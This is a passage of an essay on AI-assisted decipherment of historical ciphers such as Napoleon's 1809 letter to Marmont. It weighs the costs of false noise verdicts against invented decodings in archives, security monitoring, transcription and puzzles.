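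The most famous of these solutions is for a letter to Napoleon's general Marmont. In March 1809 Austria was about to attack, and Austrian territory separated Marmont's army in Dalmatia from the other French forces. Napoleon told his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send Marmont a coded letter saying where every French and allied army stood. The surviving letter has one line of plain French followed by 24 rows of numbers, stray letters and invented symbols.

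Carter Church, an engineer who had never broken a cipher, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a scan of the letter from a 1969 French army journal. Church (2026) explains in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* that the model first had to transcribe 1,300 characters, each about 19 pixels across. Its transcription contained 155 different signs. Common letters have several signs each, so simple letter counts don't help.

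The historian Daniel Tant had already published the meanings of 33 signs, which covered 435 of the 1,300 characters. For the rest, a program tried different assignments of letters and kept those that made the text look more like French. Signs that kept disrupting otherwise good French turned out to stand for whole words, such as *vous* and *général*. The model accepted a proposed meaning only if it worked everywhere the sign appeared. The job took about six hours.

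Church told Live Science in *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* that there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent and historically consistent text. The reading of Armstrong's letter was also coherent and historically consistent, so those qualities are not enough by themselves. Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026) adds that surviving letters between Eugène and Napoleon list the same armies in the same order, with similar numbers. But much of Napoleon's correspondence is in print, so the model may have learned what such a letter ought to contain.

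The better evidence is that a single key deciphers the whole text. Apart from Tant's 33 signs, the model had to find meanings for 122 signs, which account for 865 characters. Ten bits of choice per sign, enough to pick from about a thousand letters and words, would give the key 1,220 bits of freedom. If French has about 3 bits of redundancy per letter, as English does, 865 letters provide about 2,600 bits. The model also had some freedom in deciding which hand-drawn marks were the same sign, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

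### Had anyone read it before?

Accounts differ on how new the reading was. Live Science wrote that AI had let people read the letter "for the first time", and Church called it "unread for 217 years". The News International wrote only that the letter had gone without "a full reading" (*AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, 2026).

The more cautious wording is easier to defend. Tant's table, which the French cryptology association ARCSI hosts as *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont*, covered a third of the letter before the model started. It also lists common words, such as *de*, *que* and *vous*, with no signs next to them. Tant must have taken the 33 values from a deciphered letter or the remains of a key, or found them by breaking part of the cipher. Marmont's staff presumably had the full key and read the letter in 1809, if it reached them, but nobody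 seems to have published a complete reading before Church.

### What dismissing them would have lost

If an archivist in 1969 had dismissed the rows of symbols as meaningless, historians would have lost less than the headlines suggest. The surviving correspondence already outlined the armies' positions. The coded letter adds Eugène's reassurance to an isolated general, whom he told not to be intimidated by "un rassemblement de canailles" (a gathering of rabble), and shows what Marmont would have known just before the war. The overlap with other letters made the decoding easier to check but limited what it could add.

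Other cases came closer to losing a message. In 1670 William Perwich, an English agent in Paris, reported in cipher that French soldiers were grumbling about their king. According to Cryptiana, the 1903 edition of Perwich's letters left out the coded paragraph without any note, so its readers could not have known there was anything to decipher. The original survived, and in September 2025 one solver and a team of three independently read it. Languagehat quotes an archivist who observed that the Venetian ambassador had reported the same court gossip on the same day.

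More than fifty coded letters by Mary, Queen of Scots, went unrecognised in the French National Library for centuries, until codebreakers read them in 2023. Nobody had judged the letters to be noise, but leaving them unread had much the same effect on historians, who could not use their contents.

Tomokiyo's list also called ciphers "unsolved" without judging them to be noise. The entry for Marmont's letter quoted its first line, described the type of cipher and suggested that the code was fairly small, all of which would help someone solve it. Church says historians often leave such ciphers alone because they have more important problems, and Jaff, whose model read Urquhart's poems, also thinks a lack of human attention held many of these problems back. Sometimes the label is wrong. Tomokiyo noticed that a database of historical ciphers marked 28 letters by a Spanish ambassador as "Non-decrypted",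 although all but two of the records included the first page of a decipherment.

Before Church, the last solver to try Marmont's letter had written, "There is nothing to work on." The solver explained in the next sentence that they could not find the ciphertext published anywhere, though the first sentence alone sounds like a noise verdict. From that explanation, Church knew what was missing, and found the 1969 journal on a French academic website. If the solver had written "meaningless symbols" instead, the note would have given Church no reason to search.

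The successes of 2026 don't show how often noise verdicts are wrong, because a cipher gets onto Tomokiyo's list only if somebody already suspects that it holds a message. Nobody keeps a similar list of strings discarded as noise.

They do show that trying again now takes much less work. AFP reports that Marmont's letter could have taken weeks without digital tools. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a wasted attempt, and AI then makes a wasted attempt a twentieth as bad as it was. The threshold for trying falls from 10% to 0.05/(0.05 + 9), or about 0.6%. Many inputs that didn't justify a month of an expert's work now justify a few hours of a model's time, if somebody has kept them.

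### Archives, security, transcripts and puzzles

The person who receives a wrong verdict is often not the one who suffers from it.

| | False noise verdict | Invented decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Archives | Later historians lose a source, and may never find out | Historians repeat a false text until someone checks the key |
| Security monitoring | Possible victims suffer, and the miss may come to light only after an attack | A suspect may face a false accusation, and investigators follow a false lead |
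| Transcription | A speaker's words disappear unless someone replays the recording | A speaker appears to have said something they never said, unless someone replays the recording |
| Public puzzles | A solver gives up, but others can still try | The puzzle's author has to check it, and can reject it at once |

Archives have good reason to lean towards flagging, because a model can try a cipher cheaply and a false flag in a catalogue does little harm. Even older models can help. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* found that GPT-5.2 could do most of the work of transcribing and deciphering encrypted postcards with acceptable quality. A false reading is more harmful because later scholars build on it. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) argues that the most important condition for using AI on a historical problem is that someone can clearly prove or disprove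 the solution. Church met this condition by publishing a script that regenerates the reading. An archive could reasonably flag generously but print only readings that come with a key.

Security monitoring is harder, because time spent on one flagged file is taken from the others. The detector that flagged 10,089 files out of a million found 90 with hidden data. If each flagged file takes five minutes to examine, the work takes about 840 hours, or more than nine hours for each file with hidden data. A team with only 100 hours would do better to raise the threshold or concentrate on files from sources where hidden messages are more common. However, one missed message might precede an attack that does far more harm than the loss of 840 hours. That risk can justify a low threshold, but it doesn't justify showing investigators an invented text, which could send them after the wrong person.

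In transcription, an invented sentence looks exactly like a real one. When Whisper transcribes silence as "thank you", the error is usually harmless, but an invented symptom in a medical record could affect someone's treatment, which is a reason to leave doubtful passages out. In an emergency call, it may be better to include them, because missing a faint "he's not breathing" matters more than adding a few false phrases that the operator can ignore. If the software marks doubtful passages for a person to check, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest, that person can correct either mistake.

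Handwriting raises the same problem on a larger scale. AFP describes an AI system that transcribes 14,600 Latin pages from the archives of Notre-Dame in Paris and gets 88% to 94% of the characters right. That leaves 120 to 240 mistakes on a page of 2,000 characters. Transcribing the pages by hand would take decades, so historians may well accept the mistakes when they search the collection, but anyone quoting a sentence should check the original page.

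On a puzzle forum, a noise verdict is nearly always wrong, because puzzle authors normally include a message. It is also fairly harmless, since other people can keep trying. For K4, a chatbot could have replied that the text certainly held a message but that the chatbot could not read it. That reply would have disappointed Sanborn's correspondents but saved them the $50 they paid.

Developers will probably hear more about invented decodings than about missed messages. Someone who pays Sanborn to check a chatbot's solution finds out that it is wrong and can complain, but someone whose chatbot calls a string meaningless will probably delete it and never learn that it held a message. If developers adjusted a model only in response to complaints, they could make it call more and more inputs noise, and complaints would fall as it missed more messages. To find the missed messages, someone has to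 test the model on inputs known to contain them, much as Provos and Honeyman added tracer images to their search of eBay.
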